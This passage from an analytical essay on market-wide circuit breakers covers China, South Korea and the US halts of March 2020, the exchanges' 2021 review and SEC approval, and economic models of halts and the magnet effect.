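Those two days are a selective sample. The KOSPI had 49 sidecars by 23 September, according to Im (2026) in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, but only nine full halts. Most sidecars therefore did not lead to a halt, although the count includes pauses during sharp rises, which could not have led to one. An industry official told Lee that frequent use had weakened the sidecar as a safeguard. That seems plausible, since the sidecar is meant to make investors stop and think, and a pause that comes every week or so gives them little new information.

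### The three rules compared

| | China, January 2016 | South Korea, 2026 | United States, since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 5 percent, 15-minute halt | 8 percent, 20-minute halt | 7 percent, 15-minute halt |
| Second tier | 7 percent, market closes | 15 percent, 20-minute halt | 13 percent, 15-minute halt |
| Third tier | None | 20 percent, market closes | 20 percent, market closes |
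| Gap between first and second tiers | 2 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| Gap between first halt and closure | 2 points | 12 points | 13 points |
| Use | Two halts and two closures in four trading days | 11 first-tier halts from 4 March to 6 November | Four first-tier halts, all in March 2020 |

South Korea and the United States space their tiers similarly, and much more widely than China did. The Korean record suggests that wide spacing works, at least in the limited sense that a first halt need not lead to a second. South Korea was a demanding test because its prices were so volatile. In the first half of 2026, the gap between the KOSPI's daily high and low averaged 3.3 percent, according to Korea Exchange figures reported in Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). The seven points between the first two tiers were about twice that range, so an ordinary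 day's movement could not take the index from one to the other.

The comparison can't show that a market-closing tier set close to the first tier would have caused a rush in Seoul. The index never fell 10 percent on 6 November, so if traders had behaved the same way, it would not have reached a Chinese-style second tier two points below the first. But the dispute is about whether traders would have behaved differently with closure so near.

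Halt length probably explains little of the difference between the three countries' records. The Chinese and American halts are equally long, yet their records are very different. The Korean halt is only five minutes longer, or about 15 minutes longer if the auction is included.

The South Korean and American circuit breakers differ most in how often they are triggered. South Korea's first halt requires an 8 percent decline, compared with 7 percent in the United States, yet it was triggered 11 times in eight months, while the American one was triggered four times in more than 13 years. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, well short of Level 1, and the next morning the KOSPI fell more than 8 percent on much the same news. The same percentage decline may therefore indicate an emergency in one market but not in another.

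The make-up of the index is part of the reason. On 25 June, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together made up 57 percent of the KOSPI's market value. At that weighting, a fall of just over 14 percent in those two stocks would have been enough to halt the market even if every other share had held its price. The selling on 6 November was much broader, with 760 stocks down and 131 up, so the two companies did not trigger the breaker alone. But a rule tied to such a concentrated index can stop trading in hundreds of healthy stocks because of trouble in one industry, a risk that US exchanges reduced when they replaced the 30-stock Dow with the S&P 500.

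## March 2020: four Level 1 halts in eight trading days

The 7 percent trigger first halted the US market on Monday 9 March 2020, seven years after it came into force, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 dropped at least 7 percent below its previous close, so a quarter of those days fell within the eight trading days from 9 to 18 March.

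The underlying cause was the spread of Covid-19. In the first three weeks of February the index moved an average of only 0.7 percent a day. It then fell 3.4 percent on 24 February and 4.4 percent on the 27th. It gained 4.6 percent on 2 March because investors expected help from central banks, but lost 2.8 percent the next day. The halts began the following Monday.

| Day of halt | Trading stopped at | Day's low | Close | News behind the fall |
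|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01 percent down | 7.6 percent down | Oil prices collapsed after Saudi Arabia announced higher output, and deaths rose in Italy |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58 percent down | 9.5 percent down | Global health authorities had declared a pandemic |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18 percent down | 12.0 percent down | More of the US economy shut down over the weekend, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero |
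| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83 percent down | 5.2 percent down | General pessimism, with prices falling for several kinds of investment |

The index never reached Level 2. It came closest on 16 March, when its low was 12.18 percent below Friday's close and a further drop of 0.9 percent would have taken it to the 13 percent trigger. Even that drop might not have stopped trading, because the low probably came after 3:25 p.m., when a 13 percent fall no longer halts the market. The day's last slide began about 35 minutes before the close, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August, and the index finished just above its low.

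Prices fell below the 7 percent trigger again after every halt. On 9 March the index recovered to a 5.5 percent loss soon after trading reopened, then fell to its low for the day. On 18 March it kept falling after the reopening, then recovered almost half of the day's loss by the close.

### Stopping and restarting the market

The exchanges had not carried out a market-wide halt for 22 years, except in tests. On each of the four days, NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index reached the trigger, and kept it open until every security was trading again. The primary exchanges promptly halted all their securities, which numbered more than 9,000. The options exchanges stopped trading in about 900,000 series (a series is all the options on one security with the same terms).

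Over the four days, the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after a halt had begun. About 4,800 of these were on Nasdaq's options exchanges, and Nasdaq later changed its systems to respond faster. About 4,400 futures contracts also traded after a halt had begun, in the minute or so before CME's staff stopped the market by hand, and CME let those trades stand. An investor who bought protection half a minute into a halt could therefore lose it if it was an option but keep it if it was a future. The numbers were small, but a coordinated halt is meant to treat the stock, options and futures markets alike.

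All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and all other securities within 30. Some investors therefore waited half an hour or more to trade, although the halt itself was nominally 15 minutes. Reopening was quickest on 18 March, when every stock had already been trading for hours and the exchanges and brokers had been through three halts in the previous nine days.

Connault found that traders added new orders on Nasdaq and NYSE Arca throughout the 15 minutes of the first halt, on 9 March. The figures leave out cancellations, but the response looks better than in October 1997, when traders in New York cancelled more limit orders during the halt than they placed. Shortly before QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, reopened, the highest bid on Nasdaq was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. In normal trading these orders would match at once, but during the halt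 they had to wait, and about 25,000 shares on each side overlapped around $193.

Some traders could follow the halt better than others because only the exchanges' own data feeds showed orders arriving. The combined public feed carried almost no new information, since there were no trades or official best quotes to report. The original 1988 rule was meant to give all market participants a reasonable chance to learn of a large price move and respond, so this unequal access was a weakness in the design, though not in that day's operation.

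The exchanges also ran the halt by slightly different rules. NYSE Arca began publishing its surpluses of buy or sell orders immediately, while Nasdaq waited ten minutes, and orders on Nasdaq jumped as soon as it began publishing. Trading firms told the MWCB Working Group that such differences had caused some uncertainty, but that they knew what to expect after the first halt.

### The exchanges' review of their own rule

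The fullest official assessment of the halts came from organisations with a stake in the rule. The stock exchanges wrote it with FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, and their advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu. The exchanges were judging a rule they had written and operated, and the trading firms supply much of the liquidity that the review measured. They also had the records and had worked through the March halts, so their account of how the halts operated is probably reliable, but their verdict on whether the halts did any good calls for more caution.

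The MWCB Working Group reported on 31 March 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed volatility, as intended, without causing harm. It based this conclusion on comparisons of the four halt days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the period from 24 February to 1 May 2020, excluding the halt days.

Its main measure was quote volatility, meaning how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moves from one second to the next. Quote volatility was exceptionally high around the halts and subsided soon after the reopening auctions. In the review's detailed analysis, it fell to a level close to that of the other turbulent days in spring 2020, and only exchange-traded funds returned to something like January's level. The review also concludes that quote volatility as a whole settled at levels similar to January's, which is a stronger claim than the detailed analysis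 supports. The detailed analysis is more trustworthy because the charts accompany it.

The group also found that reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, as expected when many stocks had already held an opening auction that morning. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the two combined were close in size to the average opening auction in January, which the group took as a sign that the halts had not made liquidity disappear. But January is an easy standard to meet, because trading volume was much higher by March. The last trading day of February had already been the second-busiest in US stock market history. The five firms that had been most active in January's auctions also accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so the restart depended heavily on a few large traders.

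Single-stock pauses after the reopening were a third measure, since a large number would suggest that the auctions had set poor prices. In most groups of securities, more pauses followed rises than falls, because prices bounced at first. Pauses were most common on 16 March, when few stocks had traded before the halt. The group was satisfied that the pauses had worked as designed. They could also indicate that some reopening prices were too low, which would have hurt anyone who sold in those auctions. Funds on exchanges that kept the reopening price within a collar, and extended the auction if necessary, were less likely to pause afterwards than funds on Nasdaq, which had no such collar for these reopenings but has since adopted one.

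The evidence on the fourth halt is the least favorable to the rule. The group measured how many shares traders were offering to buy or sell at the best available prices. The amount was low on the mornings of the first three halts. But between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. on 18 March, just before the fourth, it was similar to January's level for most groups of securities, and for ordinary stocks it was slightly above the average for the rest of the turbulent period. NYSE reserves the halts for falls that may exhaust liquidity, and on this measure liquidity was not close to exhausted. This is only one measure, and quotes were moving more than usual that day. Still, the fourth halt resembles the first one of October 1997, when prices had fallen a long way but the market was still working.

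None of these comparisons can show that the halts caused the calm that followed. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the first quarter of an hour is often the most volatile part of the day, so volatility would probably have been lower by 10 a.m. without a halt. Halts also begin, by design, at extreme moments, which tend to be followed by milder ones. Comparing the halt days with days of similar falls and no halt could help separate these effects, but the only candidate was 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07 percent without triggering a halt.

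The SEC was more cautious than the exchanges. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), it agreed that the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market, but it called the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive", which is a fair reading of the data. Several academic studies have since examined the exchanges' further claim that the triggers had produced no magnet effect.

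### Futures stuck at 5 percent

Before the stock market opened on 9, 12 and 16 March, S&P 500 futures had fallen to their limit-down floor, which was then 5 percent below the reference price. Trading was still allowed at that price, but there was little of it because few people will pay $95 for something they think is worth $92.

Stocks and funds had no such floor in early trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by Optiver, a Dutch trading firm that makes markets in these products, compares the futures with SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500. While the futures were stuck at their floor, SPY kept falling, and the gap between them at times exceeded 2 percent. Combined trading in the two fell by between 50 and 90 percent, depending on which of the firm's figures one uses. SPY's share of that trading rose from an average of 4 percent to 20 percent. Each time the floor lifted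 at 9:30, the futures dropped to the level SPY had already reached.

The floor therefore only delayed the fall in futures prices by a few hours. During that time, investors who hedged with futures had to wait unless they could also trade SPY. The rules caused this split between markets in 2020, whereas similar splits in 1987 had come from overload and improvisation.

With futures stuck at the 5 percent floor, traders also couldn't tell from them whether stocks would open 7 percent down and halt at once. They could get a rough idea from SPY, whose loss passed 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m. on 9 March, but its market was much thinner.

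The exchanges could align the limits by lowering Level 1 to 5 percent or raising the futures limit to 7 percent. The MWCB Working Group opposed lowering Level 1 because the industry had found in 1997 that the triggers were too low. CME raised the futures limit on 12 October 2020 and added a moving limit of 3.5 percent to catch sudden overnight jumps. The five-minute head start for futures after a halt took effect the same day.

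If futures are stuck at their floor at 9:29 a.m. now, traders know that a Level 1 halt is likely within minutes, but they can't tell from the futures how far beyond 7 percent the market has fallen. That could matter on a day like 16 March, when SPY's highest and lowest prices before the opening were 10 percent apart. Optiver has proposed two changes, neither of which has been made. It would replace the overnight floor with a ten-minute halt and a five-minute auction, so that traders could set a new price and futures trading could continue. It would also extend coordinated halts in stocks and futures to the hours outside the regular session.

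### Halting seconds after the open

Three of the four halts came within the first six minutes of trading, which raised the question of whether circuit breakers should be able to stop the market so soon after it opens.

Connault shows that the halt on 9 March came about four minutes late because the S&P 500 was calculated partly from old prices. Until a stock's first trade of the day, the index uses its previous closing price. Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically, and all of its S&P 500 stocks had traded within two seconds. NYSE's opening is partly manual, and three seconds into the session only 200 of its 369 S&P 500 stocks had a new price. The index therefore began the day down 3.6 percent, when SPY was already down more than 7 percent, and took four minutes to catch up. With current prices for every stock, the halt would have begun at 9:30:01. The delay was less harmful than the effects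 of old prices in October 1987. When the halt ended, 28 of the S&P 500 stocks on NYSE still hadn't traded, and the last of them, a property company, opened at 10:03:44.

On 16 March the index reached the trigger in one second, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed an opening auction on their primary exchange. Since a disorderly morning in August 2015, the index has used prices from all exchanges rather than just the primary one, so many of these stocks probably had a new price from another exchange. For most large US companies, the first auction of the day came after the halt, at 9:45 or later.

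Optiver regards that delay as needless. The bad news had come out over the weekend, and investors had had all night to think about it. Another pause held up the trading they needed to find out what stocks were worth, and the firm argues that any such delay adds to volatility when people are already uncertain. Optiver makes its money from trading and can be expected to dislike halts, but its argument is good. The usual reason for a halt is that prices have moved too fast for buyers to react, which applies least after an overnight fall.

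The industry task force that met in spring 2020 considered three ways to avoid halts at the opening. The exchanges could start counting falls at 9:45, or set a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. They could also treat a large overnight fall in futures as proof that the market had already passed 7 percent, and halt trading only at 13 percent. After 9 March, several members doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds over the next two weeks as traders got used to the halts. The task force recommended no change.

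It gave several reasons for not exempting the first 15 minutes of trading. They are often the most volatile and a likely time for technical failures. News might also break at 9:29, leaving nobody time to prepare, and an exemption would complicate a simple rule. The risk of late news is probably the strongest reason, because the rule has to be written before anyone knows when a shock will come. If a halt proves unnecessary, the harm is that the market opens 15 minutes late.

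Optiver proposes measuring falls from the opening auction instead of the previous close, perhaps with triggers at 4, 8 and 12 percent. If the market opened 7 percent down, it would trade normally, and the first halt would come at 10.7 percent below the previous close. This would usefully separate the overnight fall, which investors already know about, from a new one during the day. But the index has no single opening value when some stocks take half an hour to open. Traders would also learn the day's triggers only after trading had begun, instead of at 7:00 a.m., as they do now. If the market opened unchanged, a 4 percent trigger would be lower than the 4.5 percent one that regulators and traders rejected in 1997. Optiver acknowledges the operational difficulties but not this last problem.

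### One hour of halts in a 34 percent fall

The S&P 500 fell from 3,386 at its record close on 19 February to 2,237 on 23 March, a loss of 34 percent. The four halts took up one hour of the about 150 hours of trading scheduled over that period. The index had lost 12 percent before the first halt, and it lost almost 7 percent more between the close on 18 March, the day of the last halt, and the low on 23 March.

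The rule responds little to a long decline because it measures each day's fall from the previous close. On 9 March, Level 1 was at about 2,764 points, 7 percent below the previous Friday's close. By 18 March, after falls of 7.6, 9.5 and 12 percent and only partial rebounds, it was at about 2,352. An index of 2,352 would have been a 21 percent fall on 9 March, enough to close the market for the day, but on 18 March it led only to a 15-minute pause.

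Seven straight days of 6 percent losses would add up to a slightly larger decline than that of February and March 2020, without triggering a trading halt.

This is consistent with the rule's purpose. Market makers and other buyers withdraw when prices move faster than they can judge them, and a fall spread over five weeks gives them time to judge. Such a fall may ruin investors without disrupting trading much. A halt is also a poor tool against a slow decline because it would be hard to decide when to end it. If the exchanges closed whenever the index stood 20 percent below its latest peak, the index could not recover while trading was stopped, so they would have to reopen on some arbitrary date with the index still below the trigger. The present halts avoid this problem because they end at set times and the next day's trigger levels are calculated from the latest closing price.

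The case for the daily reset is weaker when large falls come close together. Firms that lend to traders or guarantee their trades may be able to absorb one loss of 6 percent but not three in a row. In 1987, the clearing houses had the most trouble the day after the crash. The rule has no threshold for losses over two or three days, and the 2021 review didn't examine whether it should.

The 2020 decline ended for reasons that had little to do with trading rules. On 23 March the Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds without a fixed limit, and Congress was close to agreeing on a very large relief package. Prices began to recover the next day.

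### Permanent approval

The current levels were still part of a pilot program when the four halts occurred. In July 2021, NYSE applied to make them permanent, based on the exchanges' review.

In its *Order Instituting Proceedings* (September 2021), the SEC raised concerns about the proposed testing. Firms would practise for a halt, but nobody would regularly check whether the trigger levels, the index and the hours still suited the changing market. The commission acknowledged that such a check would be difficult because traders' behaviour in a real halt is hard to replicate. The proposal also did not require NYSE itself to take part in the tests.

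The SEC invited comments and received none. The same levels had drawn two rounds of letters in 2011, so the 2020 halts had apparently settled the matter for most of the industry, or at least left few people wanting to argue. In February 2022 NYSE amended its proposal, agreeing to join the tests and accepting the duties it now has to report on halts and review the rule. The SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot was due to expire, and other exchanges such as MIAX Pearl (2022) then proposed the same change.

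The duty to review addresses part of the problem that let the triggers shrink in the 1990s. Percentage triggers no longer drift when prices rise, but the way people trade can still change while the triggers stay the same.

### How close the market has come since

The S&P 500 has not triggered a halt since 18 March 2020. It came close on 11 June 2020, when it closed 5.9 percent down. It next came close on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, when it closed 6.0 percent down. A further drop of 1.1 percent would have taken it to Level 1. The index had lost 4.8 percent the day before, and the combined loss of 10.5 percent would have triggered a halt if it had happened in one day.

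Stocks slid again in the autumn of 2026, led by companies that had gained from the artificial intelligence boom. On 5 November the index fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, according to Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors feared that costly borrowing and the midterm election results would slow data centre construction, and the chipmaker Nvidia, by far the biggest drag on the index, lost 9.3 percent. From its close, the index would have had to fall another 2.7 percent to reach Level 1. Most stocks had been rising that morning, so trading might well have halted under Optiver's proposal, which puts the first trigger 4 percent below the opening.

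The selling continued in smaller steps. On 20 November the index fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row, in its longest losing streak since 2020 (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). It was then more than 10 percent below its October record. Some people on Wall Street were calling it panic, according to Lichtenberg (*BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). The day's fall was just over half of what a Level 1 halt requires, and any decline on Monday would be measured from the new, lower close.

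## Do halts calm a falling market or speed its fall?

A circuit breaker could worsen a fall in the last minutes before a halt and ease it in the first minutes after. Traders who see a halt coming may sell sooner, cancel their offers to buy, or wait. During the halt, they have time to check the news, raise money and reconsider. Economists have produced more theory than evidence on these effects because US markets have had only four halts under the present rule.

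### How a pause could bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991) made the best-known theoretical case for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. They start with the limits of ordinary orders. In a fast fall, a market order may go through far from the last price the buyer saw, and a buyer can't make a limit order conditional on who else is selling or why.

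Suppose a stock drops from $100 to $92 in a few minutes. If a pension fund is selling because it needs cash, $92 is a bargain. If the sellers know something bad about the company, a buyer at $92 may own a stock worth $85 a moment later. Such gaps in knowledge do little harm in normal trading. But Greenwald and Stein show that when a very large volume of orders arrives at once, prices can end up far from where they would be if everyone could use all the relevant information.

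A halt followed by an auction could narrow the gap, because buyers can see how large the surplus of sell orders is and everyone then trades at one price. This reasoning gives stronger theoretical support to the Brady report's hope that halts would attract buyers, but only for halts that are, in Greenwald and Stein's words, "properly designed and implemented".

A well-designed halt gives people enough time before trading resumes. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* studied pauses in single stocks around company news. When dealers had only five minutes to post quotes before trading resumed, quoted spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When the stock reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quotes, spreads barely changed and volatility rose much less. Investors in the second group also had a night to absorb the news, so the longer quoting period may not explain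 the whole difference. Still, a 15-minute halt is much closer in length to the five-minute quoting period than to the 90-minute one.

*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) also offers some evidence from the 1987 crash. It examined a small stock market that had circuit breakers and published its surplus of orders for an hour before each auction. The halts reduced both the surplus at the next day's opening and the initial loss in prices, but had no effect on where prices eventually went. This partly supports critics such as Culp, who had complained that halts only delay losses, but a smaller initial drop still helps anyone who has to sell that day.

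### When it pays to sell early

A falling market can also resemble a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models this with two rounds of trading. In either round, investors may all suddenly need cash. A market maker buys whatever they sell but pays less for each extra share, because holding more stock is risky. Nobody knows their place in the queue, so anyone who waits for the second round may sell last, at a very low price. Some investors therefore sell in the first round even though they don't need the cash.

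The choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that everyone needs cash later, *L* the discount an investor would then expect to accept, and *e* the discount from selling now. Selling early pays if

*e* < *p* × *L*

If the chance is 10 percent and the later discount is $20 a share, it pays to sell now at any expected discount below $2.

If investors sell early in case they need cash later, and that need never comes, the sales were a waste and a halt in the first round would have left investors better off. If they need cash in the first round, a halt prevents useful trades. A regulator watching prices fall usually can't tell which is happening. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that the trigger should be loose when investors are likely to need cash now, and tight when there is a moderately high chance they will need it later.

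Their least obvious result is that when the chance of later trouble is small, a very tight trigger can start the run it was supposed to stop, because it limits how much early sellers can lose. In the example above, an investor who thinks so many others will sell that the average discount now would be $4 is better off waiting. But if a halt stops trading once the price has dropped $2, no early seller can lose more than that and the average seller loses less, so selling becomes the better choice. The three economists see China's failed breaker as consistent with this, although the prospect of a full closure gave Chinese investors a more direct reason to hurry.

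Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how halts could backfire when some traders have to trade. A fund that must sell by the end of the day would normally choose the best time to do it. If a halt might shut it out, it sells sooner, when fewer buyers may be around, and pushes the price down further. The length of the halt matters a great deal, because a fund with a 4:00 p.m. deadline can usually work around a 15-minute pause at noon but not a closure for the rest of the day.

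Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two linked markets. Some traders then move from the larger market to the smaller one before the halt begins. The larger market loses liquidity but its prices become steadier, while prices in the smaller market become more volatile. Coordinated halts prevent people from switching markets during a halt, as the Brady report wanted, but not before it. A regulator who watched only the larger market might conclude that the approaching trigger was calming prices.

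### The optimist and the pessimist

Chen and colleagues worked out the magnet effect in more detail. They drafted their model in 2017, and the *Journal of Finance* published a later version in 2024 with Hao Xing as a fourth author. They deliberately model a market where nobody has secret information or panics, so any change in prices comes from the breaker itself. But a halt has nothing to fix in such a market, so the model is much better at showing the harm a halt might do than whether it is worth having.

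In the model, a single stock pays out once, at the end of the trading period, and two investors (or two groups of them) disagree about how much it will pay. One judges the stock's prospects correctly, while the other becomes too hopeful after good news and too gloomy after bad news. In a falling market, the second investor is therefore the pessimist and the first is, by comparison, the optimist. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock.

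Without a breaker, the stock's price is an average of what the two think it is worth, weighted by their wealth. If *O* is the optimist's valuation, *P* the pessimist's and *w* the optimist's share of total wealth, the price *S* is roughly

*S* = *P* + *w* × (*O* − *P*)

The second term is a premium over the pessimist's valuation, and it exists because the optimist is willing to borrow.

The breaker closes the market for the rest of the period when the price falls to (1 − α) × *S*₀, where *S*₀ is the opening price and α is the percentage fall that triggers the halt. If α is 7 percent and the opening price is $100, trading halts when the price reaches $93.

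While the market is open, the optimist can sell stock to repay part of the loan whenever prices fall. After it closes, the optimist can no longer do this, and bad enough news would bankrupt them. The model's investors will not accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimist repays the whole loan before closure. The pessimist then has nobody to lend to and must keep all their wealth in stock, which they will do only at a price that suits them. The premium at closure is therefore zero and *S* = *P*, even if the pessimist owns only a tiny share of the wealth.

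The table shows the effect on prices if the optimist holds three-quarters of the wealth and always values the stock at $2 more than the pessimist does. The last column is an illustration in which the premium shrinks slowly at first and faster near the trigger.

| Pessimist's valuation | Optimist's valuation | Price without a breaker | Price with a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98.50 | $100.50 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
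| $97.00 | $99.00 | $98.50 | $98.30 |
| $95.00 | $97.00 | $96.50 | $95.90 |
| $94.00 | $96.00 | $95.50 | $94.50 |
| $93.00 | $95.00 | $94.50 | $93.00, and the market closes |

Both investors have cut their valuations by $5.50. Without a breaker, the price falls by the same amount and stays well above $93. With one, it falls by $7, or 27 percent more, because the premium disappears as well. Near the trigger, $1 of bad news lowers the price by $1.50. Good news also moves the price more, because it makes closure less likely and restores part of the premium, so volatility rises.

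Higher volatility then makes a halt more likely. If a price moves at random with no trend, the chance that it touches a lower level before the end of the day is roughly

2 × *N*(−*d* / *s*)

Here *d* is the distance to the trigger, *s* is the standard deviation of the price move over the rest of the day, and *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. For an index 2 points above the trigger with *s* also at 2 points, the chance of reaching the trigger is 32 percent. If the breaker raises *s* to 2.5 points, the chance becomes 42 percent. The shrinking premium also lowers the price directly, which increases the chance further.

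Chen and colleagues find that this effect is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and generally grows as the price gets closer. It vanishes again when the price is so close that a halt is almost certain even without the effect. They find the opposite for a breaker that stops rises, because the prospect of closure holds the price down and makes the upper trigger harder to reach.

The effect is stronger in a market with few pessimists, because when the optimist owns nearly everything, *w* is close to 1 and there is a larger premium to lose.

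The model also helps explain why people can disagree about whether the same breaker works. A tighter trigger reduces the typical gap between the day's high and low and makes extreme gaps rarer, because trading stops. It also tends to make prices more volatile while the market is open. The breaker would therefore look better to someone who counts only the largest falls than to someone who measures volatility minute by minute.

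The MWCB Working Group defended the present Level 1 trigger partly by pointing out how rarely the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent since 1962, but for most of that time there was no trigger at 7 percent. If the model is right, a count from years without a trigger underestimates how often the market will reach one, and regulators who rely on it may set the trigger at too small a decline.

### From a closure to a 15-minute pause

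In the model, the market stays shut until the end of the period, so the model describes Level 3 or China's 7 percent trigger much better than Level 1. In a 15-minute halt, the pessimist knows that the optimist will soon be able to borrow again and that the price will again reflect both views. Holding extra stock for 15 minutes should require only a small discount. The premium might then shrink a little instead of disappearing, which would remove most of the extra volatility.

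In the model, the effects are stronger earlier in the session, when a closure would last longer. A Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes whenever it is triggered, so this result shouldn't carry over to it either. Real investors who borrow also accept some risk of ruin, so even a full closure would probably lead them to reduce their loans rather than repay them in full.

The theory's clearest warning therefore applies to Level 3, the halt at a 20 percent decline, which has never been triggered. Since 2013 the index has not fallen more than 12.18 percent below its previous close.

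In their 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues found that the breaker made investors worse off because it stopped them from sharing risk. In the published version, they find that it can either raise or lower welfare.

In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) model a magnet effect that arises when investors' estimate of the chance of a halt feeds back into the price. They find that basing the trigger on volatility instead of the price level would reduce this effect. This fits the flash crash, when the speed of the fall did more damage than its size. With a volatility trigger, though, traders would find it harder to know how close a halt was.

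In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a review written during the 2020 crash, Kodres found that theorists' conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Most halts look harmful when compared with smooth, unrestricted trading, but they look better in models where some traders know more than others. The older tests she surveyed, mostly on futures with price limits, also had mixed results.

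### Looking for the magnet in futures prices

Chen and colleagues tested their model's predictions on trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. The model also predicts how prices behave as the market nears a halt, so they didn't need many actual halts to test it. They measured the distance to the nearest trigger at each moment, then checked how trading changed as that distance shrank.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an account of the research for MIT's business school, reports that volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market neared a trigger. Sharp moves down became more common relative to sharp moves up, and trading volume was higher than usual. These findings are consistent with the model.

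Markets also behave roughly this way in any bad fall. Klement, in *Circuit breakers as strange attractors*, accepts the magnet effect but notes that volatility normally rises when prices drop. An index that is down 6 percent is 1 point from Level 1, but it has also already fallen steeply, and the results that Vereckey reports don't separate the effect of the nearby trigger from that of the fall itself. The growing tilt towards downward moves is somewhat stronger evidence of a magnet effect, since the model specifically predicts it, but panicky markets can have that tilt without a trigger.

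The rule offers some ways to separate the effect of being close to a trigger from the effect of the fall itself. Level 1 can halt trading only once a day, so on the afternoon of 9 March 2020, after that halt had been used, an index 7 percent down was 6 percentage points from the next trigger. If being close to a trigger matters, trading should have been calmer then than at a similar fall with Level 1 still ahead. Overnight moves also help, because two days can have the same fall after the opening but start at different distances from the trigger. However, a day that opens 5 percent down is likely to be more frightening for other reasons.

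The shortage of data is harder to overcome. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell 6 percent or more on only five days from 2013 until early 2021, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The effect should be easiest to see in the last percentage point before a halt, but the evidence there comes from this single crisis, while evidence from 3 or 4 points away comes from a wider range of days.

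Hui Chen, the paper's first author, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger that month, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He would base triggers on a market's normal volatility and have regulators look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The first suggestion is easy to apply, but the second would bring back some of the same-day judgement that worked so poorly in 1987, unless regulators could agree on the signs in advance.

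### The exchanges' case against a magnet

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence from March 2020 did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It noted that on 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent but stopped short of the trigger. On all four halt days, the index went on to fall well past 7 percent, to lows between 8.01 and 12.18 percent, so the threshold did not seem to determine how far prices fell. One member had also served on the subcommittee that in 2016 wanted to move Level 1 back to about 10 percent, and agreed that the events of March 2020 did not justify that change.

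The example of 11 March proves little about a magnet effect, because such an effect would make a halt more likely, not certain. If the index is 0.93 points from the trigger and the standard deviation of its move over the rest of the day is 1 point, the formula above gives a 35 percent chance of a halt. If a magnet effect raised volatility by a quarter, the chance would be 46 percent, so more than half of such days would still end without a halt.

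The falls past 7 percent test whether the trigger acts as a floor, not whether fear of a halt speeds selling. Level 1 can halt trading only once a day, so after it has done so, nobody has a reason to sell early to avoid it. A rebound would be a more useful clue. If fear of the halt had pushed prices too low, they should have risen when trading resumed. They did at first on 9 and 12 March, but not on 18 March. This is weak evidence, because prices often bounce after a steep drop anyway.

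Kodres used similar evidence to argue the other side. She thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the trigger, and she noted a New York Stock Exchange statement that on three of the four days the market then stayed near 7 percent down for much of the session. She took this to suggest a magnet effect. But neither side can tell much from where prices settle after a halt about why people were selling before it.

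The timing of the halts is a bigger problem for both. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the market was open for 4 minutes 13 seconds, 5 minutes 44 seconds and 1 second before trading stopped, less than ten minutes in total. Many stocks hadn't opened by then.

Even some of those minutes are misleading. Connault showed that on 9 March the market had already fallen past the trigger before the opening. The index's move toward the trigger on that day's chart was only a delayed reflection of that fall.

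Any traders rushing to beat the halt that morning would have had to act before 9:30. According to the MWCB Working Group's figures, early trading in that fund was five to nine times January's level on the four halt days, but it also averaged about six times January's level on the other turbulent days that spring. The heaviest mornings may have included some selling by people who feared a halt, but the figures don't separate it from selling by people alarmed by the news.

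The 18 March halt was the only one that followed a long decline during normal trading. The index began to fall at around 10:45 and reached the trigger more than two hours later, a decline the Working Group described as gradual. If the trigger had been driving buyers away, as it may have done in New York in 1997, the number of shares on offer at the best prices should have dropped. It was close to January's level.

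The evidence from 18 March therefore points against a strong magnet effect at Level 1. But it covers only one day, and most traders had by then been through three halts and knew that the market would reopen soon. The Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about Level 3, where the models predict the most trouble.

### What changed when trading resumed

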